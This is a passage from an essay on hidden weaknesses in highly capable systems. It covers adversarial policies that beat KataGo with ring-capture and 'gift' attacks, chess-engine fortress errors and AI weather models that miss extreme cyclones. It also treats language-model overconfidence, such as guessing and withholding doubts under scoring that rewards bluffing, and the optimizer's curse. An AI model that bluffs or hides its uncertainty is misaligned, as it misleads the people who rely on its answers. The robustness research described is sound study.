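For most of such a game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. With KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but slowly. In 50-game matches, the adversary still won 82 per cent at a million visits per move and 72 per cent at ten million, a setting at which KataGo takes over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer.

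The adversary beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but the adversary loses to amateurs. This could not happen if skill at Go were a single scale on which the higher player usually wins.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's co-authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in 14 of 15 games, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. The method also worked on programs that other teams had built. *Human games*, the project's record of these matches, lists six wins in nine games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, at 4,096 visits. Other players have since beaten several more programs this way.

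Wu proposed an explanation in a 2023 comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network had probably learned to judge whether a group of stones was safe by passing information about nearby empty points from each stone to its neighbours. Wu estimated that a shortcut like this would work in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. It may fail on a ring of stones because the information can travel all the way round, so that the network counts the same points again. Rings were rare in KataGo's practice games, so training did little to correct the error. KataGo also trained only against copies of itself, which shared the misjudgement and so were unlikely to exploit it.

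As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in the three years before they found it. Go experts used the system heavily during those years and could have seen at a glance that a ring was in danger. They had no reason to build one, because building a ring is a bad strategy against any other opponent.

### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's practice games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions that already contained rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then tested whether this defence would hold against newly trained adversaries, and tried two others. For the first, they ran nine rounds in which they trained an adversary to find a new attack and then trained KataGo against it. For the second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a network design that can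 relate distant parts of the board directly, whereas KataGo's network at the time worked mainly by combining information from neighbouring points.

| Program attacked | Repair | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | A year of practice from positions with rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | As above | 65,536 | 27% |
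| KataGo, May 2024 | As above, with newly found attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Experimental KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries won by capturing rings of stones. The December 2023 results, which the research organisation FAR.AI also reports in its summary *Beyond the Board*, suggest that sixteen times more search could cut an attack's success rate by more than half. But even with that much search, a later network lost most of its games to a different adversary. That is about a thousand times the search KataGo needs to be superhuman.

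KataGo quickly learned to resist any particular attack, but this resistance did not extend to slightly different rings. People found the variants about equally easy to handle. The vision transformer also failed, which suggests that the old network design was not the whole cause. However, this program was only about as strong as top humans, and Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might do better. They suspect the self-play training that all these programs share.

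Wu gave a similar diagnosis in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* on LessWrong. A ring can vary in size, contain different shapes, and be in a race to capture another group. These features combine into an enormous number of situations, and self-play explores very few of them. An adversary finds one or two that work and has little incentive to search for more, so training on those closes only part of the gap.

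Researchers also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. An adversary won 91 per cent of games this way against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received a signal marking the moves it forbade. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions did not change with the version of the rule in force. The version almost never matters, and the same arrangement of stones is usually harmless. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than the misjudgement of rings.

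KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks play much better and misread complicated fights less often. They may also judge rings better, but stronger ordinary play is weak evidence of that, because KataGo's ordinary play was already far beyond human ability when a person could beat it despite giving it a nine-stone handicap.

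### Fortresses in chess

Chess engines have shown a weakness in ordinary games, without anyone training an opponent to find it. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, has a rating of about 3,700, over 800 points above the human record. But it has long misjudged fortresses, positions in which a side with far fewer pieces has arranged them so that the other side cannot break in. A person can see that the position is a draw. An engine that relies on search examines millions of continuations, and because the stronger side keeps its extra pieces in all of them, it rates the position as winning. It may not detect the draw until its search reaches the point where the rules end the game, after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

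*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela Chess Zero built a fortress from a losing position against Stockfish, a rival engine. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish rated its own advantage at +7. Its score stayed above +3 for over a hundred moves, which corresponds to a winning chance of roughly 99 per cent or more, but Leela held the draw. *Man and machine* (2025), in The Spectator Australia, describes a similar game from April 2025, in a match that Stockfish won. Leela gave up its queen to set up a fortress, and Stockfish treated the position as an almost certain win, but the game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

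Players and developers had known about Stockfish's weakness with fortresses for years, so this gap was not hidden. It persisted partly because of how the developers choose improvements. As a commenter on the LessWrong post *Generalisation isn't actually that important* explains, every change must pass a series of games that Stockfish plays against itself, and code for detecting fortresses had not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The developers were improving the average result, and fortresses were too rare to affect it much. According to the release notes for Stockfish 18 (2026), it evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions".

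In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) studied a wider set of puzzles that people can solve but that are hard for engines, including positions named after the physicist Roger Penrose. They attribute the difficulty partly to positions unlike any in the engine's training. A program such as AlphaZero, the DeepMind system whose methods KataGo follows, also tends to settle on one very good way of playing, which may not suit an unusual position. The researchers trained a version of AlphaZero as a team of players with different styles. The team solved more of the puzzles than the original program, and was about 50 rating points stronger in ordinary games when it could choose which player to use. The researchers also note that such positions become rarer as engines improve.

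### Storms outside the training data

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, whereas traditional models calculate the physics of the atmosphere. On average, the best AI models now match or beat the traditional ones while using a fraction of the computing power. They are weaker at forecasting weather unlike any in their training data.

In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model could forecast tropical cyclones stronger than any in its training data. Their paper, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, uses "gray swan" to mean an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is missing from the historical record. To imitate such events, they removed all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from the training data of a model called FourCastNet, then tested it on real storms of category 5, the highest.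 The model could not forecast these storms accurately, although its global weather forecasts were about as accurate as those of a version trained on the full record. Comparing the two versions' overall accuracy would therefore have given little reason to prefer either one.

More encouragingly, when the researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, presumably because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024, which was unprecedented for the region but resembled storms in other parts of the world. An AI model may therefore be able to forecast an event that is new to one region but not one that is new everywhere.

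Models trained on complete records have related weaknesses. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that traditional models still did better than AI models on record-breaking weather, which is too rare to affect overall scores much. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than traditional models overall, but did worse on the rare cyclones that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

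The latest models are considerably better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 178 cyclones. The best one, FGN, beat Europe's leading physics-based system at predicting the location of about 90 per cent of the 2025 storms that could be scored. But it tended to underestimate a storm's strongest winds, which the physics-based system predicted more accurately. The researchers had to measure peak winds separately to find this problem. Overall scores would not have revealed it, because cyclones occupy only about half a per cent of the points in a global simulation. Scoring only the areas around cyclones was not enough either. A model called GenCast did better than FourCastNet 3 on that measure, but underestimated peak winds by more for the first several days of a forecast.

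Once forecasters knew the models' weaknesses, they could work on them. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, an AI model trained on global weather and a database of historical cyclones. For storms between 2023 and 2025, its forecasts of path, intensity and size were on average as accurate as leading operational models' forecasts made at least a day closer to the event. This is strong evidence that a known weakness in an AI system can be fixed. But the fix depended on decades of records of real cyclones, and no such records exist for a newly invented organism or material.

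### From narrow systems to general ones

Wang and colleagues exposed KataGo's weakness with an adversary that searched for positions KataGo misjudged, whereas natural conditions are not chosen to expose a design's mistakes. Without an adversary, the weakness might have lost KataGo almost no games for many more years. Fortresses and cyclones show that serious errors can also turn up when nobody is looking for them, but this is rare.

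A system's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on each type of case, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose a system errs in 0.1 per cent of familiar cases and 90 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and that one case in a thousand is unfamiliar. Its overall error rate is about 0.19 per cent. A tester who tried a thousand cases drawn at random from this mix would have a 37 per cent chance of meeting no unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar cases later make up half of the system's work, its error rate will rise to about 45 per cent.

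New technology can cause this change. No ecologist has ever recorded soil that contains the engineered wheat bacterium, but once farmers sow the seed everywhere, such soil becomes the usual kind. The invention itself creates the unfamiliar conditions, without any adversary. A system that compares a great many designs may also tend to pick ones whose flaws it misjudges, somewhat as an adversary would.

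A better reason for doubt is that KataGo, Stockfish and the weather models are narrow. KataGo can't learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, as an amateur can. A general superintelligence could read about the problem, count the empty points around a ring one by one, and remember to do so next time. It could also train adversaries against itself, as the researchers did against KataGo, on whatever scale its resources allowed. This would probably remove many weaknesses that come from learned shortcuts.

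However, the system would first have to notice the weakness, and training against adversaries did not uncover every variety of ring even after nine rounds. Slower thinking would not fully solve the problem either. KataGo's search, a form of slower thinking, made the program harder to beat, but it relied on the same network to choose which moves to examine and to rate the results. A general system would have more varied ways to check itself, but it would still have to decide which of its confident judgements to check.

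Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been one of the easiest domains in which to make an AI robust. The rules are exact, an opponent has only a limited choice of moves each turn, and the program's average play is far above human level. Go also meets all of Wei's conditions for a task that AI can learn well, since a program can play and score as many games as its developers have the computing power to run. If gaps survive in Go, they probably also exist in soil ecology, where one trial takes decades. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The programs that lost to the ring attack mostly learned by similar methods, so they are closer to one independent example than to half a dozen. The evidence shows that a system can be far better than any human in its field and still have a gap that people miss for years, but it gives no good estimate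 of how common such gaps are.

Language models are more likely than Go programs to develop into a general superintelligence, but their hidden weaknesses are harder to study. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly because language models in 2023 were still worse than people at many tasks, so beating one would have shown little about superhuman systems. Models have since caught up with skilled people in fields such as coding, but they have so many familiar weaknesses that researchers would struggle to pick out a rare one in an otherwise superhuman skill. In a closer equivalent of the KataGo experiment, researchers would train an adversary to find failures in a model's strongest field, then check whether people could have predicted those failures from the model's ordinary results.

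How people discovered these gaps is also a poor guide to how they would discover one in a new technology. A lost game of Go is obvious and harmless, and a bad forecast becomes obvious within days. Strong players could understand KataGo's mistake as soon as they saw it, because people already knew how to judge a ring of stones. People might have no such knowledge for judging an invention beyond human understanding, so they might see no clear sign of a mistake until it caused damage.

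## Would an aligned system know its own limits and take care?

Unlike KataGo, an aligned superintelligence could decide to be careful. It would want to avoid hurting people, so it could test a design further, ask for advice, or refuse to release anything that nobody could take back. If it took such precautions whenever it reached the limits of its ability, weak spots that people had missed would rarely lead to disaster.

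### Avoiding what cannot be undone

Rohin Shah made a version of this reply in the 2018 discussion of Christiano's definition of alignment. Shah thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated system to realise that it should help people understand their own values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they understood them. Such a system would only have to recognise and avoid the dangerous actions, even if it was not good at everything.

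Wei Dai answered that a system must already know what people care about to recognise which actions are irreversible. Nobody can reverse all the consequences of an action, so we call an action reversible if we can restore what we cared about. Rebuilding a demolished house to the same plans undoes the demolition for a buyer, but perhaps not for the family that grew up there. Dai accepted that Shah's rule could work for a system that was only slightly unsure about people's values, since it could avoid whatever was irreversible and high-impact on any plausible view of those values. If the system was very unsure, the rule would exclude almost every action, and it could do hardly anything.

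Another participant thought a system could recognise high-impact actions without knowing people's values. It could take a set of goals, even random ones, and avoid actions that greatly change its ability to achieve them. Burning down a forest, for instance, would affect its ability to do many unrelated things. The participant reported that this worked in experiments. But Shah later expected that measures of impact would face a strong trade-off between preventing every catastrophe and leaving a system able to do anything useful.

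Dai and Shah were mainly discussing uncertainty about values, but ignorance of facts causes the same difficulty, because each of these rules relies on the system's own forecast of an action's effects. Suppose the system that designed the wheat bacterium wrongly believes that it dies within weeks without wheat roots. The system would then expect that farmers could undo the release by planting something else for a season. It would class the release as reversible and cause the disaster while fully complying with Shah's rule.

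Asking people first has a similar weakness. Christiano's aligned assistant decides whether to ask a question by weighing how much the decision matters, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. Christiano accepted that it could get this wrong too. For example, an assistant that is mistakenly certain its employer prefers apples won't ask about oranges.

Shah also suggested gradually widening the range of things that AI does, with people deliberating for a long time before approving anything that seems especially impactful. This is a better safeguard against hidden gaps because it relies less on the system's judgement, but someone still has to recognise that a proposal is impactful. Dai doubted that a system could learn from history which technologies to withhold, since new ones would differ from the old in unpredictable ways.

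### The incompetence gap

In the LessWrong essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, Juggins (2025) calls the distance between what a system attempts and what it can do reliably its "incompetence gap". A surgeon who has removed a thousand appendixes and is about to attempt a first heart transplant has a large incompetence gap. Unlike a capability gap, an incompetence gap can exist even when no skill lags behind the others. More capable systems usually attempt harder things, so a superintelligence could get better at every task and still make as many mistakes as before.

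Juggins argues that knowledge comes mostly from trying things and recording what happened, so a superintelligence that attempts something radically new will have no existing knowledge to help it. One commenter disagreed, arguing that existing data contains a lot of unused know-how, perhaps enough to show how to do many things no human has thought of. How much existing data can help probably depends on the invention. The strength of a new alloy may follow from known physics, whereas the spread of a new microbe depends partly on facts about soil that nobody has recorded.

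A system that knew where its reliable abilities ended could stay within them. Juggins expects something similar, that a system may grow reluctant to do some of what people ask once it knows that it has become able to do things that could destroy it. But calibration is hardest at the edge of a system's ability, where it has the shortest record. To find out whether "99 per cent sure" means 99 per cent, a system needs hundreds of cases with known outcomes, and it doesn't have them for tasks it has only just become able to attempt. An inventor whose designs fail 20 per cent of the time still has about an 11 per cent chance of ten successes in a row. By the time the system has a long record with one kind of invention, it may have moved on to a harder kind.

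Another comment on the essay predicts that people and AI systems will keep finding and fixing failures until only those nobody can anticipate are left, and that everything will then seem to go well for some time. A long period without accidents would therefore be weak evidence that the remaining gaps are harmless.

### How well current models know their limits

Language models are often more confident than they should be, partly because developers' scoring rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a model to a student who guesses in an exam. If each correct answer earns one point, a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, compared with zero for a blank. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They also asked a model,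 DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Training can also worsen a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 graphs for GPT-4, which show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but matched it less well afterwards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right, and that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones.

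Models are most overconfident about the subjects they know least. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist, so any description a model gives is made up. Earlier research had found that models are especially likely to invent facts about rare concepts, and in this test they responded to nonexistent concepts much as they did to rare but real ones. Medicine and law are full of rare terms, and many people consult a model on those subjects because they lack the expertise to check its answers.

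In many of these cases the model may have doubts that it doesn't report. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answers are true. Inconsistent answers can also give a guess away, as the three birthdays did. A system that sincerely wanted to help would pass its doubts on, and developers could reward it for doing so. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence target *t*, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect to score

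p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and a model that is 70 per cent sure would lose 2 points on average by answering.

This scoring rule removes the reason to bluff, but developers can apply it only to questions whose answers they can check. It would not teach a model how much to trust its forecast of a microbe's spread over thirty years.

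Models can also be wrong without showing doubt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", again telling it to answer only if it knew. In ten trials, it answered "two" or "three". A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Careful thought closed this gap because the question already contained the information needed.

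A superintelligence would probably notice if it was overconfident in general and lower its confidence to match its record, but it could still have a hidden gap. Suppose a system judges each of 1,000 designs 99 per cent likely to be safe. It has all the skills it needs for 990 of them, and 988 of those are safe. The other ten depend on a skill it lacks, and only two of those are safe. In total, 990 of the 1,000 designs are safe, so the system's calibration looks perfect even though it is badly wrong about those ten. To discover this, it would have to separate them from the rest, which it has no obvious reason to do.

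A careful system could estimate how much it had never seen without knowing what that was. Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's that estimates the chance of seeing something new from the share of past observations that have occurred exactly once. If people had recorded introducing 1,000 species to new habitats, and 50 of those species each had an effect unlike any other, the system should expect about 5 per cent of further introductions to have an effect not in the records. That might be reason enough to hold back. But the method assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which is not true of a bacterium with thousands of engineered changes.

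### The optimizer's curse

Choosing between plans makes a system overconfident even if it judges each plan without bias. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in a 2006 paper. Suppose a system estimates the value of several plans. Plan *i* has a true value μᵢ, and the system's estimate is Vᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where the error εᵢ is zero on average. The system then picks the plan with the highest estimate. A plan can come top by being good or by having a large positive error, so the winner's error tends to be positive. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof:

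1. Let *c* be the plan the system chooses and *b* the plan that is truly best.
2. V(c) is at least as high as V(b), because the system chose the highest estimate. μ(c) is no higher than μ(b), because *b* is truly best.
3. Therefore V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(b) − μ(b). The system overrates the plan it chooses by at least as much as it overrates the best one.
4. The error for *b* is zero on average, so the error for *c* must be zero or more on average.

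The effect is largest when all the plans are equally good, because errors alone then decide the winner. If the errors for *n* plans are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the system overrates the winner by the highest error. The chance that the highest error is below *x* is F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the chance that a single error is below *x*. Smith and Winkler calculated the average overestimate for up to ten plans. For larger numbers, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates it as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

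| Number of equally good plans | Average overrating of the best-looking plan | Chance that the system overrates at least one plan by 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | almost 100% |

The curse weakens as the plans' true values move further apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for three plans whose true values are evenly spaced. With a spacing of 1, the average overrating is 0.54; a simulation error had made it 0.22 in the original table. With a spacing of 3, it falls to 0.07.

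If the plans are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the system picks. The danger comes when it compares the best-looking plan with doing nothing. Suppose it considers 1,000 designs, each of which would do 1 unit of harm. The best-looking design would appear to do about 2.2 units of good, and an aligned system would recommend it.

### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler also offered a remedy, which is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what was known beforehand. (*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes an independent paper from a year later that used the same kind of analysis.) If the true values are normally distributed around an average *m*, the corrected estimate is

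m + (V − m) × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error)),

where "var" is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If value and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, so a plan that looks 4 units better than average is probably about 2 units better. If the plans don't differ at all, the fraction is zero, and the system rightly treats the winner as average. In the case of the 1,000 harmful designs, it would see that even the best-looking one does harm, provided it knew that such designs are harmful on average.

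With the right numbers, this correction removes the overrating, but Ben-Haim asks where those numbers would come from. A system with a hidden gap underestimates its own error, so it corrects too little. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the system estimates that its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 when the true figure is 2. It will multiply each design's estimated advantage over the average by 0.8 when it should multiply by 0.2. The best-looking of 1,000 designs will seem about 7.2 units better than average. After the correction, the system will predict an advantage of 5.8 units, but the design will be only about 1.4 units better than average.

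The system could look for signs of this in its own estimates, which would have a standard deviation of about 2.2, twice what it expected. But the spread depends only on the sum of two variances, one for the quality of the designs and one for the error in the estimates. If the system decided that designs differ in quality more than it had thought, it would raise its multiplier from 0.8 to 0.95 and trust its estimates even more. It would need real outcomes, or estimates that did not share the error, to find out whether the quality or the error varied more than it had thought.

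The problem is worse when a gap affects only some of the designs. A 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, cited by a reader in the discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, shows that if some estimates are much less reliable than others, the apparent winner can predictably be the wrong choice. For example, suppose that the system is competent to assess 950 of the 1,000 designs, and its errors for those have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 50 depend on the missing skill, and its errors for those have a standard deviation of 3, but it believes that all its estimates are equally reliable.

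| | 950 designs within its competence | 50 designs that need the missing skill |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the best-looking design | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| What the system expects after correction | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| What the design is worth on average | 2.9 | 0.7 |

The system will almost always choose one of the 50 designs that depend on the missing skill, even though they make up only one in twenty. The search selects for them, much as the adversary steered KataGo into positions it misjudged. If the system had known about the gap, it would have chosen a design worth about four times as much.

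An error that affects every design equally would not have this effect. Smith and Winkler point out that the curse weakens when estimates share their errors, since a shared error does not favor one design over another. But the system would then be wrong about every design by the same amount, and it could not discover the error by comparing them.

Two commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post about Smith and Winkler's remedy, disagreed about whether the curse would be less of a problem for a superintelligence than for a human. One hoped it would be. The other expected it to be about as serious, because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it and a mind probably cannot model itself fully. The second view seems too pessimistic about familiar tasks, where a system needs only a record of its past errors, not a full model of itself. It is more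 convincing about new technologies, which have no such record.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, claimed that Bayesian reasoning of this kind overcomes the errors caused by choosing actions based on a noisy estimate, but withdrew the claim in the 2019 post *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it.) *AISC team report* explains that this remedy falls short in practice because the actions that look best are usually unlike those for which there is plenty of data. The system therefore has to rely on its prior beliefs about how far to trust its estimates, and those beliefs are very hard to get right. The exact calculation may also need too much computing power.

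A cautious system could compare fewer designs. In the simple case, taking the best of 10 instead of the best of 1,000 would roughly halve the overrating, though the system would miss some good designs. Milder optimisation reduces the bias without eliminating it, as a comment on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* points out. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggests examining the highest-rated choices most closely for reasons they might be worse than they seem. An aligned system would be willing to do this, and the extra scrutiny would catch many errors that come from hurried or noisy estimates. It would work less well if the system relied on the same faulty understanding when it checked again.

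### Which gaps good intentions would catch

Good intentions give a system a reason to look for its weaknesses and to act on any doubts it has. An aligned system would say when it was guessing, discount estimates it knew to be noisy, and ask for help with unfamiliar work. This could prevent a large share of the mistakes AI makes today, since many seem to involve doubts the model had but did not report.

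A careful system would also catch some gaps it did not suspect. In the discussion of Christiano's definition, Shah imagined engineers who allow for wind and traffic when they design a bridge but never think of resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm build up until the bridge fails. Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, replied that they don't need to think of it, because resonance follows from the ordinary equations of motion. An engineer who works through those equations will find the danger without looking for it. A superintelligence could work through far more of these calculations than any human, so it should be able to close most gaps that come from not applying knowledge it already has.

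Good intentions help least when a system lacks the knowledge it needs, has no doubts, and won't see the results for years. Suppose the system that designed the wheat bacterium doesn't know about one way soil microbes exchange genes, because nobody has discovered it. Nothing the system knows implies the danger, and its simulations agree with one another because they all leave out the same process. The system would willingly run more tests, but its forecast gives it no reason to.

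An aligned system could still protect people from such a gap by following a rule that applies however confident it is, such as never releasing an organism that can reproduce outdoors until a small trial has run for decades. It might adopt such a rule on its own, knowing it could have gaps it had not found. But the rule would have to cover designs the system was 99 per cent sure were safe. Most of them would be safe, and farmers would wait decades for bacteria that could have helped them straight away.

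## How can a technology pass its tests and still do great harm?

A trial reveals only the harms that people look for, and only if those harms appear at the scale of the trial and before it ends. People can try to predict other harms from what they know, but they may make a mistake or leave out a process that nobody has discovered. Human inventors have already run into these problems, most famously with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators around the world for half a century.

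### Chlorofluorocarbons

Household refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors looked for a non-toxic, non-flammable replacement and chose a CFC. Midgley demonstrated both properties to a meeting of chemists in 1930 by breathing in the gas and blowing out a candle with it. The tests were sound, and scientists still agree that this gas does not poison people or catch fire when it leaks from a refrigerator.

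The harm happened in the stratosphere, several miles up, where a layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

1. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground and do not wash out in rain, so they stay in the air for decades and gradually mix upwards.
2. In the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
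4. The new molecule meets a loose oxygen atom and lets the chlorine go: ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine atom can then start again, and may destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it.

The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them survive long enough to reach and damage the ozone layer. Engineers could have run a refrigerator for a century without discovering this, because one refrigerator holds far too little gas to have a measurable effect. The damage came from factories producing hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year.

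In the early 1970s, James Lovelock detected a CFC in the air all over the Atlantic and wrote with colleagues that it posed no conceivable hazard. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked what eventually happens to these gases and worked out that they would destroy ozone. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, almost sixty years after Midgley's team had chosen them.

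Even scientists who knew about the danger underestimated it. Their calculations predicted a slow loss of ozone over many decades, but in 1985 British researchers reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had already fallen by more than a third. The calculations had left out the reactions that convert harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones on the surfaces of ice clouds.

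Refrigerant designers today know to check for damage to the ozone layer. In 1928 they did not, so even a formal proof of a refrigerant's safety would not have ruled out that damage, because a proof covers only the harms listed in its specification.

### Castle Bravo

Unlike Midgley's team, the planners of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test, knew which harm to look for, but they still misjudged it. On 1 March 1954 they exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The yield was 15 megatons, when planners had expected 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Radioactive fallout contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen. *Castle Bravo* (2013), Kunkle and Ristvet's official history of the test, reports that it also overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation.

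The usual explanation for the bomb's high yield is a mistake about the lithium in its fuel. Natural lithium comes in two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers knew that lithium-6 would help produce energy, but supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert when it was not. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use this story in *Probing the Improbable* as an example of how a scientific model can fail.

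However, the story is false, according to Bates and Chadwick (2024) in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. It was plausible because scientists' estimate of how readily lithium-7 reacts did rise more than sixfold within months of the test. But when researchers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bomb, repeated the calculation with modern software, they found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield. A second laboratory got similar results with its own software. Seventy years after the test, Bates and Chadwick can only suspect some other flaw in the original calculations, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme conditions, and they think the real reason for the error may never be fully understood.

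Bravo's high yield was not the main cause of the harm. The designers had warned the safety staff that 15 megatons was possible, and Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have reached inhabited atolls even at the expected yield. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud 45 miles across within ten minutes, compared with 75 miles for Bravo.

The more serious mistake was about where the debris would go. Researchers could account for only about 5 per cent of the debris from a 10.4-megaton test in 1952. The rest seemed to have stayed in the stratosphere, where it would spread out and lose most of its radioactivity before coming down. Bravo's planners did not consider this proven, so they added safety margins. They allowed for twelve hours of fallout instead of six, and for a path that widened by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. They also included smaller particles, which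 doubled the size of the danger zone.

But the planners still assumed that dangerous fallout would come from a column of debris 15 miles wide. The explosion threw heavy particles of coral into a cloud about 100 miles wide at the top, and these fell quickly. Potentially lethal fallout began to reach the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. The planners had been cautious about every quantity in their model, but the model left out dangerous fallout from the wider cloud. Extending the danger zone by about 40 miles to allow for that cloud would have put Rongelap and a second atoll inside the zone.

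Extrapolating from a smaller test did not help either. Naval researchers scaled up the fallout measured after a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada, and their result put the inhabited atolls well outside the hazardous area. Bravo was about 14,000 times as powerful as the Nevada test and took place on wet coral instead of dry soil. People who tried the engineered wheat bacterium in 500 fields and then sowed it in ten million would be extrapolating by a factor of 20,000.

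### What a clean record shows

Suppose each trial of a technology has the same chance *p* of failing, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, known as the 95 per cent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the "rule of three".

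| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6.3 million |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 99,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

Three good seasons in 500 fields give 1,500 trials, if each field counts as one trial per season. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 500, which would allow 20,000 failures a year across ten million fields. The true rate could be much lower and still be dangerous. Suppose that once in a million trials the bacterium picks up a gene that lets it displace other soil microbes. The chance of seeing this during the three seasons of testing would be about 0.15 per cent, but farmers with ten million fields should expect it about ten times a year. Since the bacterium reproduces, a single occurrence might be enough to do great harm.

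The 1,500 trials are not fully independent, because all 500 fields share the same few years of weather. If a harm depends on an unusual season, the effective number of trials is closer to 3, and the bound rises to 63 per cent. None of the trials ran long enough to test for a harm that takes ten years to develop.

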